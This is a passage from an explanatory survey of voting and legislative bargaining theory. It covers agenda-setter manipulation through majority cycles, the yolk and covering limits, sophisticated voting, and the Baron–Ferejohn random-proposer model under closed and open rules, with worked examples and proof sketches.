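With only four policies, the setter needs luck to find a useful cycle. When policies are points in a space with two or more dimensions, cycles are almost unavoidable. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that voters judge policies by their straight-line distance from an ideal point. He proved that, unless some point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

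Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains the geometry behind this. With three members, a point and its mirror image across the line through two members' ideal points are equally far from both of those members. Every point on the segment between the point and its image is closer to both. So if the setter proposes a point on this segment just short of the current point's mirror image, those two members, who are a majority, vote for it.

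In the earlier example with straight-line distance, P wants (0,0), Q wants (4,0) and R wants (0,4). Let (2,2) be the standing decision. Each row of the table shows the next motion and the members who vote for it:

| Standing decision | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Start |
| (2, −1) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | P and Q |
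| (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Q and R |
| (−3, 1) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 4.2 | P and R |
| (2.5, 6.5) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 | Q and R |

After four votes, all three members are worse off than at the start. A fifth motion, to return to (2,2), would pass unanimously and complete a cycle.

The setter can use the same method to reach any target:

1. Take the centre of the circle that just fits inside the triangle of ideal points. Any standing decision is on the same side as this centre of at least one of the triangle's three sides (extended as lines). Its mirror image across that line is further from the centre.
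2. By repeating such moves, the setter can push the standing decision as far out as necessary.
3. Once a majority is closer to the target than to the standing decision, the setter proposes the target, and it passes.

The method fails if some point is unbeaten, because no sincere majority will leave it. With an odd number of members who have different ideal points, an unbeaten point exists only if one member's ideal point is at the centre and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. The economist Charles Plott described this demanding symmetry condition in 1967. For three members, it requires all three ideal points to lie on one straight line.

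McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a majority path connects almost any two points even when members do not rank points by straight-line distance, as long as their preferences are continuous and no two members' preferences coincide locally. The path can end at a point that every member likes less than the starting point, as in the table.

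Goel and Lee's groups avoid this because their median beats every other point, so a setter who faced sincere voters could not lead them away from it.

### How far a single vote can move the group

McKelvey's theorem does not specify how many votes the setter needs. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that the number can be impractically large. They measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is unbeaten and the yolk has a radius of zero. A larger yolk means the group is further from having a Condorcet winner.

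For three members, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. For P, Q and R, its centre is at about (1.17, 1.17) and its radius is about 1.17.

Let *r* be the yolk's radius and *d* the distance from its centre to the standing decision. The largest possible outward move goes straight through the centre and out the other side:

1. Along any line through the standing decision, the points that beat it lie between it and its mirror image across the median line at right angles to that line.
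2. Every median line touches the yolk, so this median line is at most *d* + *r* away from the standing decision.
3. The mirror image is therefore at most 2(*d* + *r*) away from the standing decision, which puts it at most *d* + 2*r* from the centre, on the far side.

A single vote can thus take the group at most 2*r* further from the centre, and *k* votes at most 2*kr* further. If the yolk's radius is 0.1, the setter needs at least 20 votes to move the group from the centre to a point 4 away. To come close to the maximum at each step, the motions have to jump back and forth across the space.

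A rule against large changes makes it even harder to move outwards. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk with a radius of 1 when no motion may be more than 6 away from the standing decision. From 2 away from the yolk's centre, one vote can still take the group up to 2 further out. The maximum falls to about 0.6 from 10 away and about 0.2 from 30 away.

Moving inwards is much easier. The setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the standing decision. If the standing decision is more than 2*r* from the centre, one vote is enough to reach the centre.

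Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points when there are many voters. P, Q and R are an extreme case because their yolk takes up much of the triangle, so the chain in the table is a poor guide to what a setter could do in four votes with a large legislature.

McKelvey's setter also needs several other advantages:

- The setter knows everyone's preferences.
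- Members vote for a motion even if they prefer it only very slightly.
- Members vote sincerely.
- The status quo is on the ballot in the first vote, not the last.

The rule about the status quo matters because Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo in the last vote. The final decision then has to beat it directly, so the setter can do no better than in Romer and Rosenthal's single vote.

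### When voters see the whole list in advance

In the four-policy example, suppose the setter must announce the list *y*, *x*, *w* before the first vote, and the voters are sophisticated. Voters 2 and 3 know that if *x* beats *y*, *w* will then beat *x*. Both prefer *y* to *w*, so they vote against *x* in the second vote and *y* wins. The setter gets their third choice from the same list that gave them their favourite policy under sincere voting.

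The setter does better by announcing *x* and then *y*. The first vote is then between *x* and *z*, and the winner faces *y*. Since *x* would beat *y* but *y* would beat *z*, the first vote is effectively between *x* and *y*, and *x* wins. Voter 1 votes for *x* despite preferring *z*, because *z* would lose to *y* in the last vote.

The setter cannot get *w* with any list, because *z* covers it. Option *a* covers option *b* if *a* beats *b* and every option that beats *a* also beats *b*. Here *z* beats *w*, and *y*, the only policy that beats *z*, also beats *w*. In *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, Miller (2006) compares ten versions of this definition, which differ mainly when ties are possible. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast used the version given here.

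Shepsle and Weingast first presented *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* in 1981. In the version they published in 1984, they proved that a setter who fixes the list in advance can obtain an option if and only if the status quo does not cover it. This means the option beats either the status quo or another option that beats the status quo.

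The setter can obtain such an option *q* with the same trick used for *x* and *y*. If *q* beats *p*, and *p* beats the status quo, the setter lists *q* first and *p* second. If voters reject *q*, they will get *p*, so a majority accepts *q*.

The setter cannot obtain an outcome *q* that the status quo covers. To be the final result, *q* would have to beat every other outcome that the list could lead to. But *q* loses to everything that beats the status quo, so none of those other outcomes could beat the status quo. Since the status quo also beats *q*, sophisticated voters would reject every motion, and the status quo would survive.

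In a space with two or more dimensions, this keeps the setter within 4*r* of the status quo's distance from the centre, however long the list is. Shepsle and Weingast thought that a setter could often still get close to their own ideal point. Feld and colleagues reply that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that the limit is much tighter if the yolk is small.

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which alternatives can win under this kind of agenda and showed that some alternatives can never win even though nothing covers them. *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) shows that two-candidate elections and cooperation in small committees also lead to uncovered alternatives.

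The covering limit applies only if later motions can replace a motion that has passed. If the first motion to pass were final, the setter could get *w* by proposing *w*, *x* and *y* in that order. In the last vote *y* would beat *z*, so in the second vote *x* would beat *y*, and in the first *w* would beat *x*.

### When the setter chooses each motion after the last vote

A setter who doesn't have to announce a list can respond to each result but can't commit to future motions. Ali and colleagues, who published an earlier version of their paper as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, ask which of these effects is larger. In their model, the number of rounds is known in advance, and everyone votes as if their own vote were decisive.

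The table shows the final decision in the four-policy example, given the standing decision and the number of rounds left:

| Rounds left | From *w* | From *x* | From *y* | From *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *w* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *x* |
| 3 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

In the last round, the setter proposes their favourite among the policies that beat the standing decision. From *z*, only *y* can pass.

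Now suppose *z* is standing with two rounds left, and the setter proposes *y*. If the proposal fails, the last round will produce *y* anyway. If it passes, the last round will start from *y* and produce *x*. The vote is therefore effectively between *x* and *y*, and the proposal passes.

With three rounds left, the setter again proposes *y*. Rejecting it leads to *x* and accepting it leads to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*. They then vote for *x* in the second round and *w* in the third, because each of these votes is also effectively between *w* and *x*.

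| Voters | How the setter chooses motions | Motions | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | In advance or one at a time | *y*, *x*, *w* | *w* |
| Sophisticated | In advance | *x*, *y* | *x* |
| Sophisticated | One at a time, with three rounds | *y*, *x*, *w* | *w* |

The voters understand exactly what will happen and still end up with a policy that all three like less than *z*. They cannot hold out for *z*, because voters 2 and 3 would accept *y* in the last round. A majority therefore accepts *x* in the round before, and because the voters foresee that too, a majority accepts *w* in the first round. The setter could even propose *w* immediately, and it would pass by two votes to one because rejecting it would lead to *x*.

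A binding agreement to reject every motion would save the voters from this. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken the setter.

### When the setter always wins

The example works because the setter can always find an improvement. Ali and colleagues call a choice problem manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer.

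The main theorem covers any finite set of policies where nobody is indifferent between any two of them. When the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one, the setter gets their favourite policy in every equilibrium, from every starting point, if and only if the problem is manipulable.

To prove this, let φ(*p*) be the setter's favourite among *p* and the policies that beat *p*. In the example, φ(*z*) = *y*, φ(*y*) = *x*, φ(*x*) = *w* and φ(*w*) = *w*.

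1. With one round left and *p* standing, the result is φ(*p*).
2. With two rounds left, rejecting the motion leads to φ(*p*). The setter can therefore pass only motions that lead to φ(*p*) or to something that beats it. The best of these results is φ(φ(*p*)), and the setter obtains it by proposing φ(*p*).
3. By the same reasoning, each additional round applies φ once more.
4. Each application gives the setter a better result until φ no longer changes the policy. In a manipulable problem, this happens only at the setter's favourite.

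The theorem holds whether or not a motion that passes is final. If it is final, the setter proposes the eventual outcome immediately. Ali and colleagues also prove a version for continuous policy spaces, in which the setter can get as close as they like to their best possible result if there are enough rounds. That version requires voters to resolve the same tie the same way every time.

If the problem is not manipulable, the freedom to choose later can hurt the setter. In an example with the same setter's ranking, majorities prefer *x* to *w* and *z*, *w* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *w*. A setter who commits to the list *w*, *y* gets *w*, because rejecting *w* would lead to *y*. Without this commitment, if *z* were still standing in the last round, the setter would propose *x* instead of *y*. Voters know this, so they reject *w* and get *x*.

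### Why a deadline helps the setter

The setter also needs the voters to know that the process will end. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier models, by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong and by Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, in which the process can continue indefinitely. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, it stops only when a motion fails or the setter proposes the standing decision.

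Under this rule, a setter who starts from *z* in the original four-policy example gets only *y*:

- If *x* were standing, the setter would propose *w*, and it would pass. Accepting *x* therefore means getting *w*.
- If *y* is standing, voters reject both *x* and *w*, because both lead to *w* and a majority prefers *y*.
- If *z* is standing, voters also reject *x* and *w*, but they accept *y* because they know it will last.

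With a deadline, the setter gets *y* if there is one round, *x* if there are two, and *w* if there are three or more. The setter can get *x* in the last round because there is no time left to replace it with *w*. The prospect of *x* makes a majority willing to accept *w* in an earlier round.

Ali and colleagues prove that, in general, more rounds never hurt the setter as long as there is a last round, and that the setter never does better with no deadline than with a single round. A setter may therefore gain from creating a deadline, for example by tying a bill to a date when the government must raise its debt limit. This advantage depends on the setter keeping control until the deadline, because if the proposer changes, someone else may make the last motion.

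Real legislatures have such a deadline for some decisions, like an annual budget, which has to be ready by a particular date. If there is no upper limit on the number of rounds, and each round has only a small chance of being the last, the model without a deadline is a better guide.

### Why a line is different

On a line, extra rounds do not help in this way. Suppose A, B and C again want 1, 4 and 9, the standing decision is 6 and A is the only proposer. With one round, A gets 2, as in the single vote.

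With two rounds, A still gets 2 and cannot reach 1. If the first motion fails, A will propose 2 in the last round and it will pass, so the members compare any first motion with 2. B and C both prefer 2 to anything lower, so they reject any first motion that would lead to a lower outcome. The same argument applies to each additional round, so A gets 2 however many rounds there are.

A can get stuck at any number from 1 to 4, because A doesn't want to move up and B and C won't vote to move down. If the process starts at 3, A cannot change the decision. The problem is therefore not manipulable, and B's position at the median limits A even though B never makes a motion.

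More generally, a Condorcet winner prevents manipulability unless it is the setter's favourite. No alternative beats it, so a setter who starts from it cannot move the group.

### Adding more issues

With at least three issues, the setter can almost always find an improvement. Ali and colleagues prove that if voters judge policies by straight-line distance from their ideal points in three or more dimensions, the problem is manipulable for almost every arrangement of those points. In three dimensions, this holds whenever no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane.

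Their proof combines two small moves:

1. Take the plane that passes through the standing decision at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal point. A small move within this plane costs the setter almost nothing. If the step is a tenth as long, the cost is about a hundredth as large.
2. A plane almost never has a Condorcet winner, so some small move within it wins a majority.
3. Add a small shift towards the setter's ideal point. If it is small enough, the same majority still prefers the new point to the standing decision, and the setter's gain from the shift can exceed the small cost of the first move.

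With only two issues, the first move has to stay on a line instead of a plane. The median voter on that line may already be satisfied, so there may be no move that wins a majority. In two dimensions, the problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose.

A setter with one or two issues can therefore gain by bundling them with others, even if the decision on the added issues is already what the setter wants. The setter can offer changes on those issues to win over different majorities in successive votes, and still end up with their ideal outcome on every issue.

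With enough rounds, the setter wins even if the voters' ideal points are close together and the setter's is far away. But the limit from the yolk still applies, because each round either leaves the outcome unchanged or replaces it with one that beats it. If the voters nearly agree, the yolk is small and the setter may need very many rounds. With three issues, a setter therefore has less power over a like-minded group in a short session than the theorem might suggest.

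### Adding money

Money gives the proposer a faster method. Suppose A has brought the group to 2 and can now combine a motion with payments, where each member values one unit of money as much as one step. A proposes to move to 1 and have C pay 2 units to B and 1 to A. B loses one step but gains 2 units, so B is better off and votes yes, which lets A move the group past the earlier limit of 2.

This is possible whenever some voter still has something to lose, because the setter can take a little from that voter and share it among everyone else. Ali and colleagues show that this works under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto, including most supermajority rules.

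Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. Suppose three voters and a non-voting setter divide 100 dollars, and the current division gives the voters 40, 30 and 20 and the setter 10.

| After round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Voter 1 accepts the first motion because rejecting it would not save the 40 dollars. The setter would still have two rounds, enough to take everything from voters 1 and 2. Both expect to end up with nothing either way, so they are indifferent and vote yes.

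If a motion needs *q* of *n* votes to pass, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. With nine voters, three rounds are enough for any required majority up to six votes, but requiring eight votes raises that maximum to nine rounds.

The result in the table depends on how indifferent voters behave. Ali and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which voters accept a motion when indifferent in the last two rounds but reject it earlier. Voter 3 then keeps the 20 dollars, however many rounds there are. The setter cannot win over the indifferent voters by offering each a little more in an early round, because everyone knows the setter will take it back later.

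## Random proposers dividing a fixed budget

An agenda setter who loses a vote can try again, because nobody else may propose. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) removed this monopoly in *Bargaining in Legislatures* by choosing a new proposer at random after every failed motion. In their model, legislators divide a fixed budget among their districts, and each cares only about their own district's share. The first motion to pass is final.

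No division of a fixed budget is a Condorcet winner, because someone can always propose taking one member's share and spreading it among the others, who are a majority. The members' preferences alone therefore do not determine the result.

### The price of a vote

Let the budget be 1 and let the number of members, *n*, be odd.

1. Chance picks a proposer. Each member has a probability of 1/*n*, whoever proposed before.
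2. The proposer names a share for every member.
3. Under a closed rule, the members vote on this motion as it stands.
4. If a majority accepts, the process ends and each member gets the named share. Otherwise a new round starts at step 1.

If no motion ever passes, everyone gets nothing. Each failed round multiplies the value of any later share by a discount factor *d* of at most 1. This factor can represent impatience, or the chance that a member will still be in office in the next round.

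Baron and Ferejohn focus on stationary equilibria, in which members act the same way whenever they face the same situation, regardless of what happened earlier. The derivation below follows Squintani in *Models of Elections*. Let *v* be the payoff a member expects at the start of a round, before the proposer is randomly chosen.

1. A member who helps to defeat a motion gets another round, which is worth *dv* today. So members accept any share of at least *dv* and reject anything less.
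2. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes from others. The cheapest way to get them is to pick that many members at random, give each of them *dv*, and give the rest nothing.
3. The proposer keeps 1 − (*n* − 1)*dv*/2. This is more than *dv*, so proposers would rather pass such a motion now than wait.
4. A member has a 1/*n* chance of being the proposer and an (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) chance of being one of the members the proposer pays. Therefore *v* = (1/*n*)(1 − (*n* − 1)*dv*/2) + ((*n* − 1)/(2*n*))*dv*. The two terms with *dv* cancel, which leaves *v* = 1/*n*.

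A vote therefore costs *d*/*n*, the first motion passes, and the proposer keeps 1 − *d*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

| Members | *d* | Proposer | Members who get a share | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | One gets 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | Two get 0.18 each | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.505 | 50 get about 0.0099 each | 50 |

With three members and no discounting, each member expects 1/3 of the budget before the proposer is drawn. The proposer then offers one member 1/3, keeps 2/3, and leaves the third member nothing. With five members and a discount factor of *d* = 0.9, the proposer must offer 0.9/5 = 0.18 to each of two other members.

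The proposer's share falls as the group grows, but never below half. The gap between the proposer's share and each supporter's widens, because the proposer can win each vote with a smaller share. With *d* = 1, the proposer gets twice as much as a supporter in a group of three and 51 times as much in a group of 101.

The members who get nothing would rather have sold their votes for less than *d*/*n*. But they cannot make a binding promise to do so, and once they receive a low offer, they do better to reject it and wait for another draw.

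### Why the fallback hardly matters

The fallback is zero for everyone, as it was for some of the Oregon school districts. In a single vote, this would let the proposer take the whole budget, because the other members would get nothing even if they voted the proposal down.

Adding a second round changes this. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) work through a version in which everyone gets zero if the second motion fails too. The second proposer takes everything, so before the second draw each member expects 1/*n*. The first proposer must therefore offer *d*/*n* for a vote, the same as in the version without a deadline. The fallback is still zero, but first-round voters compare the motion with their continuation value, the worth of going on to the next round.

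A single setter who can propose again after a rejection also has to beat the proposal that voters expect next, but the same setter makes both proposals. Under random proposers, members who reject a motion may get to make the next one themselves, so the current proposer has to offer them enough to make up for losing that chance.

A better chance of proposing also raises the price of a member's vote, which can be a disadvantage. Suppose three members have unequal chances in the two-round version, with *d* = 1:

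| | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Price of their vote in the first round | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Expected share before the first draw | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first and second members both buy the third member's vote because the third accepts the smallest share. The third buys the second's. Nobody buys the first member's vote, so the member most likely to propose has the lowest expected share. But if the chances of proposing are 50%, 30% and 20%, the first member has the highest expected share, at 0.40 against 0.30 for each of the others, though this is still below the first member's chance of proposing.

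### When members remember the past

Baron and Ferejohn prove that, without the restriction to stationary strategies, any division of the budget is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium if there are at least five members and *d* is greater than (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 for five members and 0.515 for 101.

The five members with *d* = 0.9 meet this condition. To see how they could sustain equal shares of 0.2, suppose they all follow this plan:

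- Every proposer offers equal shares, and everyone accepts.
- If a proposer offers anything else, a majority rejects it. The next proposer gives the offender nothing and makes that majority better off than the rejected motion would have.
- If the next proposer does not do this, that proposer becomes the offender.

Suppose a proposer makes the stationary offer of 0.64, 0.18, 0.18, 0 and 0. The next motion can give 0.25 to each of the other four members. After the delay, this is worth 0.225 to each of them, so all four reject the first motion and the first proposer gets nothing.

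No other division of the budget would pass either. The three smallest shares among the other four members always add up to at most three quarters of the budget. The next round's budget is worth 0.9 of the current one today, so the next proposer can always offer those three members more. They therefore vote against the current proposal, and it fails because they are a majority.

The same plan works for very unequal divisions, including one that gives the whole budget to a member who never proposes. The members only have to agree on who will be punished and how.

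Baron and Ferejohn object that such plans are too complicated. Members have to know the whole history of offers, and newly elected members may not. The punishment can also depend on people who have no reason to carry it out. If the offender is randomly picked to propose again, the plan requires them to propose a division that gives them nothing, and they comply only because any other motion would also bring them nothing.

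Stationary strategies are much easier to follow, so members may naturally expect one another to use them. They also give a definite prediction. Cho and Duggan report that Hülya Eraslan proved in 2002 that the Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium is unique among stationary equilibria, even if the members do not treat each other symmetrically.

Cho and Duggan nevertheless point out that the concept of equilibrium does not exclude the other strategies, and that long-standing institutions may develop norms that depend on the past. This is a serious objection for legislatures, which divide money every year and have time to establish a custom of equal shares. The shares of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 follow from self-interest only if the members also ignore what happened before.

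### Letting another member amend the motion

Under an open rule, a second member, chosen at random, responds to a motion before any vote. This member can either endorse the motion, which brings it to an immediate vote, or offer an amendment. If there is an amendment, the members choose between it and the motion. The winner becomes the motion on the floor in the next round, when another randomly chosen member can endorse or amend it. Each amendment therefore adds a round of delay.

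The US House of Representatives chooses between open and closed rules in practice. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) cites figures from the political scientist Barbara Sinclair showing that restrictive rules covered 15% of bills in 1977–78 and 66% in 1991–92.

Squintani works out Baron and Ferejohn's equilibrium for three members. Suppose *d* = 1, and the proposer keeps *s* and offers 1 − *s* to one partner. Let *V* be the proposer's expected payoff once the motion is on the floor, and let *W* be the excluded member's.

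1. Half the time, chance picks the partner, who endorses the motion, and the proposer gets *s*. Otherwise it picks the excluded member, who makes the same offer to the same partner and leaves out the original proposer. So *V* = *s*/2 + *W*/2.
2. The excluded member becomes the proposer half the time and otherwise gets nothing. So *W* = *V*/2.
3. The partner could also amend the motion and become the proposer. To prevent this, the offer must be worth as much as proposing, so 1 − *s* = *V*.

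The solution is *s* = 3/5, *V* = 2/5 and *W* = 1/5. If the motion survives, the proposer gets 0.6 and the partner 0.4. The motion has a 50% chance of surviving, so the proposer's expected share is 0.4. Under a closed rule, the proposer gets 2/3 for certain and the partner gets 1/3.

If delay reduces payoffs enough, the proposer avoids the risk by paying both of the others. With three members, this happens when *d* is below about 0.73. At *d* = 0.5, for example, the proposer keeps 1/2 and gives each of the others 1/4, and whichever of them is picked at random endorses the motion.

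For larger groups of patient members, Baron and Ferejohn predicted that the proposer would pay half of the other members. Frechette and colleagues, who tested the model in the laboratory, give the predictions for five members and *d* = 0.8. Under the closed rule, the proposer keeps 0.68 and gives 0.16 to each of two others. Under the open rule, the proposer keeps 0.52 and gives 0.24 to each of two others, and the first motion has a 50% chance of passing. The open rule seemed to produce a more equal division but take one extra round on average.

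### Voting for a motion without endorsing it

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, show that in larger groups the trade is much worse. Baron and Ferejohn tacitly assumed that anyone willing to vote for a motion would also be willing to endorse it. But these decisions have different alternatives:

- A member who refuses to endorse a motion can amend it and become the proposer. An endorsement therefore costs *d* times what a proposer expects.
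- A member who votes against an endorsed motion sends the group back to a random draw. A vote therefore costs only *d* times what an average member expects.

Proposers expect to receive more than the average member, so it costs more to buy a member's endorsement than a member's vote. A motion needs a majority of votes but only one endorsement, so the proposer can save money by paying most supporters just enough to vote yes. These supporters would amend the motion if they got the chance, but they vote for it once someone else has endorsed it.

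The table shows the effect for 51 members when delay barely reduces their payoffs. The middle row applies Britz and Gersbach's formulas to the 25 endorsers that Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

| Rule | Proposer | Endorsers | Members paid only to vote yes | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 51.0% | Not needed | 25 at 2.0% each | 0 |
| Open, with 25 endorsers | 5.6% | 25 at 3.8% each | None | 1 |
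| Open, in equilibrium | 26.9% | 7 at 5.4% each | 18 at 2.0% each | 6.1 |

In each case, the other 25 members get nothing.

Twenty-five endorsers are too many because the proposer gains by paying one of them only enough for a vote. This saves about 1.8% of the budget, which the proposer keeps if one of the remaining 24 endorsers is randomly selected. That happens 48% of the time, so the average gain is about 0.87% of the budget. The change also lowers the chance of an endorsement by two percentage points. An amendment would leave the proposer with an expected 1.9% of the budget instead of 5.6%, so the average loss is only about 0.07%.

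The proposer can keep cutting endorsers until seven remain. Dropping the seventh would save about 0.41% of the budget on average but lose 0.50%. Adding an eighth would cost about 0.55% but gain 0.50%.

For patient groups of nine or more, the equilibrium number of endorsers is the whole number *k* for which *n* lies between *k*² − *k* and *k*² + *k*, so *k* is roughly the square root of *n*. Each motion has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of an endorsement. The average delay is therefore (*n* − 1 − *k*)/*k* rounds, and it also grows roughly with the square root of *n*. In an assembly of 435, the size of the US House, 21 members would endorse a typical motion, and the average delay would be nearly 20 rounds.

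The open rule still divides the money more equally than the closed rule, but the proposer's share is nearly five times what it would be with 25 endorsers. If delay is costly, the open rule can leave even the members it is meant to protect worse off. With 51 members and *d* = 0.5, the open rule leads to an average delay of four rounds, and the expected value of the budget falls to a third of the original. Each member other than the first proposer then expects 0.47% of the original budget, compared with 0.49% under the closed rule. The first proposer expects 9.6% instead of 75.5%.

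Baron and Ferejohn's prediction about the number of endorsers is more accurate in small groups. With up to seven patient members, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer pays half of the others enough to endorse the motion. Britz and Gersbach therefore suggest that a large legislature could let a small, representative committee divide the money under an open rule, then vote on the committee's decision under a closed rule.

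Their results concern a family of equilibria in which amenders take the previous proposer's share for themselves and redistribute the other shares at random. Britz and Gersbach do not rule out other stationary equilibria with different properties. Their main analysis lets an amendment replace the motion without a vote, but they show that the same equilibria exist when members vote on amendments, as in the original model.

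*Legislative Process with Open Rules* also finds that Baron and Ferejohn's equilibrium, which divides the members into three groups, does not always exist. Equilibria with four groups become more common in larger legislatures and lead to long delays. Britz and Gersbach's equilibrium for 51 members has four groups: the proposer, the endorsers, those who only vote yes, and those who get nothing.

### The same procedure on a line

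*A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice* (Banks and Duggan, 2000) extended the closed-rule model from dividing money to choosing policies. The proposer is still chosen at random, and the first motion to pass is still final. But when the policies lie on a line, the proposer's advantage disappears as the members become patient.

In the running example, A, B and C have ideal points of 1, 4 and 9. Suppose each member values a decision at 10 minus its distance from their ideal point, and values never reaching a decision at zero. Each member has a 1/3 chance of being the proposer.

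A can get closer to 1 only with B's vote, and C can get closer to 9 only with B's vote. Let *r* be the greatest distance from 4 that B will accept. In a stationary equilibrium, A proposes 4 − *r*, B proposes 4 and C proposes 4 + *r*. If B rejects a motion, the next decision will be 2*r*/3 away from 4 on average. At the limit, B is indifferent between accepting and waiting:

10 − *r* = *d*(10 − 2*r*/3)

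This gives *r* = 30(1 − *d*)/(3 − 2*d*). The table compares the result with the share that a proposer keeps when three members divide a budget:

| *d* | Proposer's share of a budget | A proposes | B proposes | C proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and C cannot together pass a proposal that B would reject. At *d* = 0.9, A accepts nothing above 4.7 and C accepts nothing below 3.5, and B would accept everything between those two numbers.

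Patience has such different effects because a proposer dividing a budget can get the one other vote they need from either member, while on the line A and C both need B. When the members divide a budget, each expects only 1/3 from another round, even if they lose nothing by waiting, because the next proposer may leave them out. On the line, if B lost nothing by waiting, B would reject any offer at the limit, since B has a one-in-three chance of proposing next and getting exactly 4. The limit therefore has to shrink until every proposal is 4.

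In *Bargaining one-dimensional social choices*, Cardona and Ponsatí (2006) explain that a proposer dividing a budget can give each member exactly the amount needed to win their vote, whereas a proposer choosing a single number must offer the same number to everyone. A number that just satisfies the supporter whose vote is hardest to win gives the other supporters more than they required, and the proposer cannot take back the excess.

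The fallback loses its influence here too. In the single vote with a fallback of 6, A could get 2 and C could get 6. In Banks and Duggan's first model, failing to decide is bad for everyone. In a later version, summarised by Cho and Duggan, an existing policy stays in force until a motion passes. The stationary outcomes approach the median as the members become patient, whatever that policy is. Delay is possible only if the existing policy is already at the median, so it doesn't change the result.

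### Why punishments fail on a line

These results assume stationary strategies. Without that restriction, punishments can sustain any division of a budget. Cho and Duggan's convergence result, described earlier, does not need the restriction, and their proof shows why such punishments cannot sustain outcomes far from the median.

1. Take the lowest and the highest number that can pass in any equilibrium after any history. Suppose that they stay on opposite sides of the median however patient the members become.
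2. A majority likes one of these two extremes at least as much as the other. Suppose this majority leans towards the highest. The lowest is then the worst number that can pass for every member of that majority, because a member's worst point in a range is always at one end.
3. For the lowest number to pass, at least one member of this majority must like it as much as what would follow a rejection.
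4. But after a rejection, that member always has some chance to propose. If the member proposes the median, there is also some chance that it passes, or that bargaining leads to something almost as good. Rejection is therefore better than the lowest number, so the lowest number cannot pass.

The same argument applies if the majority leans the other way.

The next proposer can punish one member when the group is dividing a budget, and share the money among everyone else. If the group is choosing a single number instead, a move that hurts a member on the left helps members on the right, and the group cannot leave any member worse off than the worst number that could pass would.

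The fourth step of the proof is the hardest, because members vote one after another and later play may depend on who voted which way. Suppose there are five members in order along the line, and the median member votes first, in favor of the median. Members 1 and 2 might still defeat it with the help of member 4, who prefers the median but fears that a yes vote would let member 5 bring about something worse. If the votes alternate between the two sides, the last two voters are on opposite sides of the median. Both would reject it only if each liked what follows at least as much. Under Cho and Duggan's assumption that each further step hurts more than the one before, this is possible only if what follows is the median itself. The proof therefore requires every voting order that starts with the median member to have some minimum chance of occurring.

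*Core equivalence in collective-choice bargaining under minimal assumptions* (2021) connects the two cases for members who do not mind delay at all. It shows that an alternative belongs to the core, the set of alternatives that no majority would agree to replace, exactly when a stationary equilibrium exists in which every member proposes it. On a line with an odd number of members, the core is the median. When members divide a budget, the core is empty, so no single division is one that every proposer would choose. The result also holds when the chance of proposing depends on what the members did in the previous round, as it does when the outvoted member proposes next.

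### Decisions that combine money and policy

When the proposer is chosen at random and bargaining ends as soon as a majority accepts a proposal, a patient proposer can therefore receive two thirds of a budget or have no advantage. The outcome depends on whether the matter being decided lets the proposer leave someone out.

Many real decisions combine both kinds of matter. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, study a legislature that divides a budget between projects for particular districts and goods that benefit everyone. Members who care more about the collective goods can end up with less of them. They will vote for a motion that provides some of a collective good even if their own districts get little else, so the proposer can provide less of it and direct more money to the proposer's home district.

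Volden and Wiseman find that spending on collective goods can fall as members' desire for them rises. They use this to explain why reforms that try to limit spending on special interests often fail.

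## Known proposal order and decisions that can be reopened

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, chance picks each new proposer. Any member might be next, so the current proposer must offer a member some share to win their vote. Many groups instead take turns in a set order or announce the next proposer in advance. Members then know who would gain from a rejection, and everyone else will vote yes for a small share.

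### A fixed rotation in which the first motion to pass is final

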